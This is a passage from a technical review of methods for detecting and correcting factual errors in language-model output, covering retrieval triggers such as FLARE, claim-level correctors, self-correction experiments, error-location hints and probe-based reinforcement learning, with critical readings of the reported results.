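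The pattern could also appear without errors spreading from one sentence to the next. Suppose a model gets 20% of its sentences wrong on half of the topics and 75% wrong on the other half, and that errors within a topic are independent. Overall, 47.5% of its sentences are wrong, as in the experiment. The second sentence is wrong 63% of the time after a wrong first sentence, compared with 33% after a correct one, only because an error in the first sentence makes it more likely that the topic is one the model handles badly.

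A better test is to plant an error and see what follows. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. They then altered the facts in each first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue from the altered version. An automatic checker, which agreed with human annotators on 89% of facts, measured the share of facts that were correct:

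| | First sentence | Second sentence | All later sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original first sentence | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered first sentence | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The planted errors barely affected the second sentence and had no harmful effect on the rest overall. In the unaltered biographies, errors in neighbouring facts were only weakly correlated (about 0.1), and errors further apart were not correlated. However, accuracy fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned reliably. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several.

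This weakens the case for repairing text as the model writes it, but doesn't refute it. GPT-4o is a stronger model than the one Varshney and colleagues used, and a wrong birth date affects little else in a biography. A wrong birthplace could lead to more errors, as in the example of Varnholt's childhood on the Jutland coast, and an early repair would prevent them. The gap between 25% and 14.5% may also exist because Varshney and colleagues' method can leave the search results in the prompt for the next sentence, which could make that sentence more accurate even if errors don't spread.

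### FLARE: search, then write the sentence again

FLARE, the method in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), uses uncertainty more simply. It drafts the next sentence and keeps it if every token has a probability of at least $\theta$. Otherwise it searches for relevant documents, adds them to the prompt and has the model write the sentence again, without checking whether the draft was wrong. It never searches when $\theta = 0$ and searches for every sentence when $\theta = 1$.

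FLARE also uses the draft to form the search query. Since a wrong word in the query could retrieve the wrong documents, FLARE either removes low-probability tokens or has a model write a question about each uncertain phrase. In the Varnholt sentence, a cut-off of 0.5 would remove "Aarhus" but also "born", which the search needs. A question such as "Where was Ilse Varnholt born?" avoids this problem. In the experiments, the two approaches performed about equally well.

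Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with GPT-3.5 on up to 500 examples from each of several datasets. 2WikiMultihopQA questions require combining two facts, StrategyQA questions are yes/no and require general knowledge, and ASQA questions are ambiguous and need long answers. Scores are percentages of exact matches with the reference answers.

| When the software searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA |
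|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 |
| Once, using the question | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 |
| For every sentence, using the previous one | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 |
| When the draft is uncertain (FLARE) | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 |

FLARE did best on all three, but it differs from the other methods in more than what triggers a search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searching for every sentence with the upcoming sentence as the query scored 48.8, so most of FLARE's 12-point advantage over searching with the previous sentence comes from a better query. Removing uncertain tokens from the query raised FLARE's score from 48.8 to 51.0, so the uncertainty signal also helps decide what to search for.

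The researchers tested the trigger by varying $\theta$. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy stopped rising once FLARE searched for about 60% of the sentences, so the trigger saved searches without improving accuracy. On StrategyQA, where a single search did worse than none, accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences. The trigger seems to have improved accuracy there by keeping unhelpful documents away from answers that were already right. However, the experiment didn't compare the trigger with searching for the same number of randomly chosen sentences. FLARE brought no significant gains on short dialogue replies or on open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

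### Does the trigger improve accuracy or only save searches?

Later comparisons were less favourable to FLARE. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) tested 35 methods for deciding when to search, all with Llama-3.1-8B, the same copy of Wikipedia and 500 questions from each of six datasets. One of the simplest methods has the model answer without searching, averages the entropy over the answer's tokens, and searches once if the average is high. The table gives the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

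| Questions | Never search | Always search once | Search if entropy is high | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 (0.88) | 45.0 (2.07) |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.4 (0.95) | 23.8 (2.08) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 65.0 (0.30) | 64.8 (1.39) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.8 (0.93) | 42.4 (2.85) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 (0.99) | 37.2 (4.07) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 (1.00) | 9.0 (3.10) |

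The entropy trigger clearly beat constant searching only on TriviaQA, where it scored 4 points higher with 70% fewer searches. Constant searching did worse than never searching on TriviaQA, as it did on StrategyQA in the FLARE experiment. On the other five datasets, the trigger searched for nearly every question and scored about the same as constant searching.

FLARE did worse than a single search on four of the six datasets. It did better on 2WikiMultihopQA, but so did IRCoT, which scored 45.4. IRCoT searches after each reasoning step until it has an answer, regardless of the model's uncertainty, so FLARE's advantage on multi-hop questions may come from searching several times.

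Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, designed a stricter test. They compared a confidence trigger with two kinds of simple rule: using the same number of passages for every question, or using more passages for randomly selected questions. All the methods had the same limit on the average number of passages per question. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B first answered without passages, and the average log-probability of that answer served as the confidence score.

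They also derived how much any trigger could gain. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of questions that the model gets wrong without passages and right with them, and $\rho^-$ the share for which passages turn a right answer into a wrong one. A perfect trigger gets every question right that either option gets right. Its accuracy is therefore the accuracy without passages plus $\rho^+$, which equals the accuracy with passages plus $\rho^-$. Its advantage over the better of the two constant rules is

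$$\min(\rho^+, \rho^-).$$

If passages rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one, always reading them is nearly as good as choosing perfectly when to read them. The table applies this reasoning to four of the researchers' seven settings, with accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points. In the "small pool" setting, the search covers a few passages collected for each question, and these usually contain the answer. In the other three, it covers 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

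| Setting | No passages | Five passages | Fixed ($\rho^+$) | Spoiled ($\rho^-$) | Largest possible gain | Gain from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, small pool, 8B | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 8B | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia, 8B | 23.7 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 32B | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 1.0 |

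The last column uses a limit of two passages per question on average, while the largest possible gain assumes no limit. Using confidence helped most when passages fixed many answers and spoiled many others, but even then it achieved well under half of the possible gain.

When the limit averaged half a passage per question, the trigger beat the simple rules in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. Most questions get no passage under that limit, and confidence predicts better than chance which ones need help. Confidence was little better than chance at predicting whether five passages would be better than one. An uncertain answer may therefore be a reason to search, but the degree of uncertainty doesn't indicate how many passages to retrieve.

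Reading fewer passages doesn't always save time, because the model has to write an answer before the software can measure its confidence, and this takes nearly as long as answering with one passage. To be faster than always reading one passage, a trigger that chooses between none and one has to skip the search for 73% to 96% of questions, depending on the setting. When Dong and colleagues gave the trigger and the simple rules equal time, the trigger kept its advantage in only three of the seven settings. The extra time matters less for repair, because the draft already exists. But Dong and colleagues and Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested short answers, and the results may differ for long texts.

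A better trigger might do more. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, search when a model's answers disagree. Their method, Rowen, asks six rewordings of a question in English and Chinese, and also asks a second model. If the answers conflict, it searches the web and has the model correct its original answer. Ding and colleagues compared it with their own versions of FLARE and of Varshney and colleagues' method, all using ChatGPT:

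| Method | TruthfulQA: truthfulness score | Searches | StrategyQA: accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 47.9 | 0 | 61.4 | 0 |
| Varshney and colleagues | 50.0 | 7.2 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 2.1 | 61.2 | 3.9 |
| Rowen | 59.3 | 1.5 | 75.6 | 0.5 |

The two older methods barely improved on ChatGPT or did worse. Ding and colleagues think unnecessary searches may have added misleading text. When they replaced Rowen's check with average token entropy as the trigger for searching, the scores were 52.2 and 72.0. This suggests the choice of trigger matters, though they tuned Rowen's settings and took the entropy from a different model, Llama-2-7B. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues retested Rowen, it reached only 19.6% on SQuAD, compared with 31.2% for always searching once. It also made about 7 to 10 searches and 29 to 80 model calls per question, depending on the version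 and the dataset.

A trigger can also fire too late. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) gives examples in which DRAGIN, a method that checks single tokens, generates several wrong tokens before it searches, or never searches. The paper proposes tracking how entropy changes from token to token instead. For models that reason at length, *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) combines several signals to score each reasoning step, which adds only 8% overhead to the reasoning.

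Signals from inside the model can be unreliable, so *QuCo-RAG* (2025) estimates uncertainty from the model's training data instead. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), standard uncertainty measures may fail to rise when retrieved evidence contradicts the answer. A low uncertainty score for a repaired sentence is therefore weak evidence that the sentence agrees with its source.

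### Correctors that check every claim

Some correctors don't use the writing model's uncertainty. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) combines a critic with an editor. The critic splits a finished answer into single claims and searches the web for passages about each one. A language model then judges whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and how the passages relate to one another. The critic gives each claim a starting probability of 0.5, then uses these judgements to compute the probability that it is true.

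Claims that end up below 0.5 count as false, and those that remain at exactly 0.5 count as unverified. The editor, another language model, receives the false claims with the related evidence, then rewrites the answer and removes the unverified claims. The critic scores the new version, and the software keeps it only if the share of supported claims has risen. The software can repeat the process until the share is high enough or stops improving.

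To test such systems, the researchers built VELI5, a set of 17,522 questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Half of the answers are the most popular ones from the forum, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. FactCorrector produced the reference corrections. The experiment used 200 of the answers and four language models. The table shows the percentage of supported claims.

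| Corrector | Llama-3.3-70B | Mixtral-8x22B | Granite-4.0 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 78 | 70 | 74 | 62 |
| Model's own knowledge | 95 | 91 | 94 | 72 |
| Search on the question only | 96 | 91 | 86 | 79 |
| RAC (search on each claim) | 91 | 86 | 88 | 85 |
| FactCorrector | 97 | 93 | 93 | 84 |

The original answers were the same in every column, so the range from 62% to 78% reflects how differently the four models judge them. The scoring also favours FactCorrector, because the evaluator is the same system as its critic. Rewriting from the model's own knowledge did nearly as well with three of the models, perhaps because their training data included the same forum posts.

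Evidence mattered more for biographies written by ChatGPT. When gpt-oss-120b rewrote them from its own knowledge, the share of supported claims fell, while FactCorrector raised it substantially. On history questions, where the original answers were already about 89% accurate or better, FactCorrector changed little, and most of the other correctors either didn't help or made the answers worse. The condition for a net benefit would lead us to expect this.

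Human reviewers also checked 30 of the VELI5 corrections. They judged that FactCorrector fixed 67% of the incorrect claims but preserved only 61% of the correct ones. Correct claims that the editor left out also count as not preserved, so this measure is stricter than the 3.06% damage rate of Varshney and colleagues, which counts only correct sentences that became false.

In another test, the researchers gave the correctors 100 true claims, each with both supporting and conflicting passages. The correctors should have left every claim unchanged. A separate language model judged that FactCorrector kept the meaning of 60% to 87% of the claims, depending on which model FactCorrector used. Rewriting from the model's own knowledge kept the meaning of only 17% to 30%. So searching for evidence on every claim risks changing the meaning of correct text when the sources disagree.

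Checking every claim also requires many model calls. The critic makes roughly one call for each pair of claim and passage, so an answer with 7 claims and 20 passages takes about 140. Checking only uncertain claims would reduce this number, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues didn't test this.

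## Experiments that tell an editor where the error is

When a system detects errors and then rewrites them, its final accuracy doesn't show which step worked. *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026), for example, prompts a language model to find unsupported claims and revise them without outside evidence, and reports better factual consistency on five tasks. If such a system leaves "Aarhus" in the Varnholt biography, it may have missed the error, or it may have found it but failed to supply the correct city, Odense.

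Researchers can separate finding errors from fixing them by giving one editor the same text several times and changing only the information about the error. The request might contain no hint, a warning that the text has an error, a mark on the sentence, or a mark on the word "Aarhus". With perfect marks, the recall $R$ in the earlier formula is 1 and the false positive rate $F$ is 0. Any remaining errors are failures of correction, so the experiment measures only the success rate $s$. The difference between the editor's results with perfect marks and with a real detector's marks is the most that better detection could add for that editor.

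Marking where an error is also tells the editor that there is an error, and the editor usually gets another attempt at the text. Either of these could improve the text even if the mark were in the wrong place. The most informative experiments therefore include, for comparison, an editor that is told there is an error but not where, or one that is given a random location.

### Knowing only that an answer is wrong

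*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the least specific hint, whether the answer is right. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the software stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, while in the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

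| Model and questions | First answer | Two reviews, no answer key | Reviews with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Reviewing answers without the answer key lowered accuracy every time. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review request on two other models, and none helped. They conclude that the models can't judge whether their own answers are correct.

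The gains with the answer key are less impressive than they look. The software blocks revisions to correct answers, so the damage rate is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Some of the gain comes from guessing again. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that tried two of the remaining four at random would correct half of its wrong answers, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 corrected.

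A review can also help for reasons unrelated to the error. In an earlier study of a constrained writing task, the review request described the task more fully than the original request did. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller description into the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### The true location against a random one

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, told models where the error was. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in four kinds of puzzle, with almost perfect agreement, and software did most of the marking in the fifth. Five models then tried to find that step themselves. The best,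 GPT-4, found the exact step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 53% of the solutions.

To test correction separately, the researchers gave the error's true location to software that controlled PaLM 2. The software deleted the wrong step and everything after it, sampled a different step in its place, and let the model finish. The model received no description of the error, so the location only determined where it restarted. For comparison, the software also restarted the model from random locations.

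| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers corrected: true location | Random location | Correct answers spoiled: true location | Random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

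Using the true location roughly doubled the corrections in four tasks and more than tripled them in bracket matching, where the solutions were longest. Random restarts also corrected some answers, probably because restarting anywhere before the first mistake gives the model another chance to avoid it. The figures for spoiled answers are less reliable because most tasks had only 45 correct answers, so 6.7% is just three answers.

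Even when PaLM 2 was given the true location of the error, between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so the paper's title slightly overstates how well the model can correct errors.

About 85% of the answers in this test were wrong, and a more accurate model would benefit less. For the object-tracking task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the same rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. At about 87%, accuracy would not change.

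The researchers also simulated imperfect detectors by supplying the true location in some cases and a wrong one in the rest. Once the location was right about 60–70% of the time, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of correct answers spoiled in most tasks. The researchers trained a small classifier on four tasks and tested it on the fifth, where it located the error correctly only 6–38% of the time.

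### Models that look for the error themselves

Newer models can locate their own errors more often, at least when they are told that an error exists. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Each model wrote one reasoning step at a time. If the final answer was wrong, the model had to name the first wrong step, and the software restarted the reasoning from there.

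In 60–80% of cases, the restart came at or before the first error, so the text the model kept was correct. When the model instead wrote its reasoning as continuous text and quoted the part it thought was wrong, this happened in only 30–45% of cases. Restarts from correct text fixed the answer two to four times as often as restarts that kept an error.

That comparison is weaker evidence than Tyen and colleagues' random restarts. A mistake that is easy to locate may also be easy to fix, which would produce the same pattern even if the location made no difference. The reference locations were also uncertain, because they came from three other models, which all chose the same step in only 51% of the solutions.

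When the models also had to decide whether an answer was wrong, they spoiled 10.9% of their correct answers and fixed only 6.2% of their wrong ones. Taking nine verdicts instead of one, and requiring all nine to agree, meant they spoiled fewer correct answers (6.0%) but also fixed fewer wrong ones (3.5%).

Searching for the error's location helped check the verdict that an answer was wrong. When a model judged an answer wrong but couldn't find a wrong step, or ran out of attempts, its revisions had often spoiled a correct answer. Samanta and colleagues changed the software to restore the original answer in both situations, and self-correction then fixed more answers than it spoiled.

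A model's own guess about where the error is can also make correction worse. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, giving models these guesses as hints lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate on school mathematics from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. The abstract reports that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of only 30 errors, an increase that could be chance. The guesses may often have been wrong, or they may have kept the models on a mistaken line of reasoning.

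Other recent results are mixed. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to find the error in a student's solution even when given the reference solution. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several open models and found that the models often corrected them while continuing the same response. This may be an easier test, because the model didn't make the planted error itself and may still give the right step a high probability.

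### Marks on paragraphs, marks on words

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared error marks of different precision. Its detector, TokenHD, is a language model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that reads a finished solution and gives each token a score from 0 to 1. TokenHD doesn't write out reasoning, so it takes much less compute to run than a large model that explains what is wrong.

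For training, GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and four other models marked the errors in them. The researchers combined these marks into a weighted average, giving more weight to models whose marks were closer to those of GPT-5 and o3. Most tokens are correct, so a detector could do well in ordinary training by giving everything a low score. To prevent this, the loss for a token with average mark $a$ and predicted score $\hat{s}$ is

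$$\ell = -\left[w_1\, a \ln \hat{s} + w_0\,(1-a)\ln(1-\hat{s})\right],$$

where $w_1$ is the share of tokens with low marks and $w_0$ the share with high marks. If 5% of the tokens have high marks, $w_1$ is 0.95 and $w_0$ is 0.05, so an error counts 19 times as much as a correct token.

On Math-500, a set of competition problems, the largest version reached a token-level F1 of 65% on wrong solutions and left 99% of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged.

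The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini correct its own wrong solutions from Math-500. They always told the model that its answer was wrong. Depending on the condition, it also received marks on whole paragraphs, TokenHD's marks on words, "oracle" marks, or no information about where the error was. It had up to three attempts, each starting from its most recent solution.

| Marks in the solution | Corrected at the first attempt | Corrected within three attempts |
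|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Paragraphs | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Words, from TokenHD | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| Words, from the oracle | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The paper doesn't give the number of solutions, but all of these percentages fit a total of 236, which would mean the model corrected 40, 45, 47 and 48 solutions within three attempts. Min and colleagues emphasise that TokenHD reached 98% of the oracle's rate, but the model reached 83% of that rate without being told where the error was. The gap between no location and the oracle is about eight solutions, which could easily be chance. The gap is larger at the first attempt, with 20 solutions corrected without a location and 34 with the oracle, so accurate marks probably help the model find a correction sooner.

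GPT-5 and o3 each marked the errors, and the oracle marks are the average of their results. Scored against this average, GPT-5 alone had an F1 of 87% and o3 had 82%, so the two disagreed about some words. Human raters scored the quality of the mathematics marks at 4.63 out of 5, so mistakes in the marks are unlikely to be the main reason that 80% of the solutions stayed wrong.

A lack of ability doesn't fully explain the low rate either. In another test on the wrong solutions, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten new solutions to each problem, and at least one was right in 56.4% of cases. Each further attempt adds less on average than the one before, so three attempts should succeed in at least three tenths as many cases, or about 17%, and probably more. Revising a marked solution may therefore be no better than starting again.

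One possible reason is that the wrong solution is still in the prompt. If that solution uses an unsuitable method from the first line, the model may keep the method and change only the marked calculation. Tyen and colleagues avoid this by deleting the wrong step and everything after it before restarting.

TokenHD's scores were more useful for choosing among the ten new solutions. With the best of three scoring rules, the chosen solution was right in 35.2% of cases, compared with 25.8% for a majority vote. Generating and scoring ten solutions takes more computation than making three corrections, but it doesn't require an answer key to decide when to stop.

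### Flagged sentences against flagged facts

In mathematics, a model can sometimes work out the right answer once a hint shows it where the error is, but it can't work out a birthplace it hasn't learned. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested location hints on 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3, the same passages that Manakul and colleagues used for SelfCheckGPT.

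FactSelfCheck scores facts instead of sentences. It writes each fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ilse Varnholt, born in, Aarhus). The best variant on these biographies works as follows:

1. A language model lists the entities in the text and the relations between them.
2. It uses these lists to extract the triples from each sentence.
3. It checks each triple against 20 other biographies sampled from the same prompt, and answers whether each sample supports the triple.

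Each fact's score is the share of samples that don't support it. This is SelfCheckGPT's agreement score applied to a fact instead of a sentence. If four of ten samples support Varnholt's birthplace and all ten support her profession, the birthplace triple scores 0.60 and the profession triple scores 0, so the birthplace is the one for an editor to change.

The extra detail requires about three times as many model calls. The passages average about 8 sentences and 23 facts, so FactSelfCheck needs roughly 470 calls per passage and SelfCheckGPT about 160.

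In the correction experiment, GPT-4o revised each passage without access to any sources. Depending on the condition, it received the sentences that SelfCheckGPT had flagged, the facts that FactSelfCheck had flagged, or neither. GPT-4o then compared every corrected sentence with the person's Wikipedia biography.

| Hint | Factual sentences | Non-factual sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
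| Flagged sentences | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Flagged facts | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Sawczyn and colleagues report a 35.5% increase in factual content, but that is relative to a low starting point. The absolute increase is 8 percentage points. With about 1,900 sentences, a difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 2-point gain from flagged sentences might be.

Nearly two thirds of the sentences were still wrong after the best revision. Human annotators had found errors in 73% of the original sentences, so revising without a hint seems to have achieved almost nothing, though the human and automatic judgements may not match exactly. Many of the subjects are fairly obscure, such as a Bosnian goalkeeper, so GPT-4o probably didn't know the right details. Evidence from a search might have helped more than a better list of errors.

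It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the finer division into facts. In a separate test on 5,488 facts, which GPT-4o had labelled using Wikipedia, both detectors caught about 95% of the false ones. But FactSelfCheck wrongly flagged 832 of the 1,783 correct facts, or 47%, while SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores wrongly flagged 68%. The editor may have done better with FactSelfCheck's list simply because it contained fewer false alarms. Both detectors flagged most of the text, so neither list helped much in locating the errors.

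Several features of the design make the 8 points uncertain as an estimate for other texts. The researchers set both detection thresholds to the values that worked best on these same passages, although they note that tuning on this dataset is unsound. GPT-4o was both editor and judge. The editor without a list also wasn't told whether the text contained errors, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of warning the editor about errors from the effect of telling it where they are. The researchers also didn't test a list of the truly false facts, which would have shown how much the edits could improve with better detection.

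The measure could also reward vague writing. If the editor replaced "born in Aarhus" with "born in Denmark", the sentence would become true but less informative.

### Confident facts as a source for doubtful ones

An editor without a search engine might still find evidence in the rest of the text. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this with ConFix, a method described in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*. ConFix splits an answer into facts, measures the model's confidence in each, and treats those below the answer's average confidence as doubtful. For each doubtful fact, the model either revises the details, using the confident facts as references, or replies that there is no error. ConFix accepts a revision only if the model is more confident in it than in the original.

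GPT-4 compared the revised facts with the originals:

| Model | Facts revised | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 108 | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| Vicuna-13B | 83 | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Llama-2-13B | 418 | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B | 207 | 7% | 13% | 81% |

A fifth model, Vicuna-7B, revised only two facts. For the three larger models, revisions helped more often than they hurt, but between a fifth and a third of them made the fact worse. For Llama-2-7B, 167 of the 207 revisions made the fact worse, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the model's poor calibration. The method uses the model's confidence both to choose which facts to revise and to decide whether to accept the new version, so if a model is confident in false statements, the method can accept its mistakes.

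Confident facts can help only if they are relevant to the doubtful one. If the model is confident that Varnholt grew up on the island of Funen, Odense becomes much more likely than Aarhus. Her nationality and profession don't help, because all four candidate cities are Danish. The experiment didn't compare these revisions with revisions made without the confident facts, so it doesn't show what those facts contributed. The models detected between 0.15% and 31% of false facts, so most errors never reached the editor.

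### Highlights for human editors

People can look things up and test a correction, so they might benefit more from being told where an error is. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short tasks with faulty code from OpenAI's Codex. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on improbable tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that other programmers tended to change. Both kinds of highlight covered about 200 characters in total.

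| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, up to a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests that the final code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that the programmer changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens that the programmer changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Rating of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit over code without highlights. The highlights often fell on new variable names, the start of a function and words such as "if" and "return", where the model had several acceptable ways to continue. This is the same problem as "born" in the Varnholt sentence. The highlights also missed obvious errors, such as a keyword that doesn't exist in the programming language.

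Highlights on likely edits made programmers significantly faster than highlights on improbable tokens. The evidence that they made programmers faster than no highlights is weaker, and the difference in tests passed could be chance. To create the edit highlights, Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine other programmers fix the code in advance, six per task, and highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. The highlights therefore largely revealed where the code needed changing. A tool for new code would have to predict such edits, which is much harder. Still, the experiment shows that pointing to the right place can help people, and that low probability is a poor guide to that place in code.

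Translators already use a similar signal, called quality estimation. It predicts how good a machine translation is without comparing it with a human one, and some versions mark the words that are probably wrong. The 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) set a task in which software corrects translations using quality estimates.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested word-level highlights with 42 professional editors, who corrected machine translations in two language directions. The study compared four kinds of highlighting, including highlights from a trained system and others based on the translation model's uncertainty. How well the highlights worked depended heavily on the subject of the text, the language and the editor's speed. Human-made and automatic highlights had only modestly different effects, so a more accurate detector might not have helped these editors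 much. Sarti and colleagues see this as a gap between how accurate highlights are and how useful they are in professional work.

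## Training a model to correct what a probe flags

A hint about an error helps little if the model hasn't learned to use it. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal activations of AI models, used reinforcement learning to train a model to repair its own flagged claims. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the best ones. Rewards for factual claims are usually hard to compute, because checking a corrected birthplace takes a web search and training needs millions of such checks. The researchers used probes to compute the rewards instead. Their complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, while the trained model without the probes reduced them by 10%.

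### Four probes and three choices

The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. It wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts from Obeso and colleagues' expanded LongFact collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, picked out about 65 checkable claims per answer and looked each one up twice. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported. The rest were undecided, and the researchers, unlike Obeso and colleagues, didn't count them as hallucinations.

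They used these labels, and Gemini's grades of Gemma's attempted repairs, to train four probes:

1. The localisation probe finds the boundaries of each claim by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it.
2. The classification probe reads the activations across a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is false. It flags the claim at 0.7 or above.
3. The correction probe reads a proposed correction and estimates the probability that it fixes the error without adding a new one.
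4. The retraction probe reads a proposed retraction and estimates the probability that it withdraws the part that is wrong.

Suppose the classification probe flags "Aarhus" in the Varnholt biography. In a separate prompt, the software tells the model that a student wrote the text and a grader doubts this claim. The model can maintain the claim, correct it ("actually, she was born in Odense") or retract it ("I'm not sure where she was born"). It is instructed to correct the claim only if it knows the right answer and to retract it if unsure. The model can't search the web. The software can then insert the reply after the error and let the model continue writing. The error isn't deleted, so readers see "Aarhus" followed by the correction.

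Before training, Gemma handled false claims badly. Of 1.14 million false claims, it maintained 39%, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini judged 15% of the attempted corrections successful, compared with 69% of the retractions.

### Rewarding corrections over retractions

During training, the model wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim and learned from how each reply's reward compared with the group's average. The correction and retraction probes scored each reply using the activations it produced in a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The original Gemma also judged in writing whether each reply was readable and specific. An unreadable reply received a reward of −0.2, and a vague one received 0.

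Since retracting is easier than correcting, the researchers reduced its reward in two ways. They multiplied it by 0.65, and they subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ that rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the usable replies:

$$\text{reward} = 0.65 \cdot \text{clip}(\text{score} - \lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.2\,(\text{share of retractions} - 0.4)$$

The clip function keeps the value between 0.10 and 0.95. If a retraction of Varnholt's birthplace scores 0.90, it earns 0.585 when $\lambda$ is 0 and 0.39 when $\lambda$ is 0.30. A specific correction that scores 0.50 earns 0.50, which is less than the retraction earns when $\lambda$ is 0 but more when $\lambda$ is 0.30.

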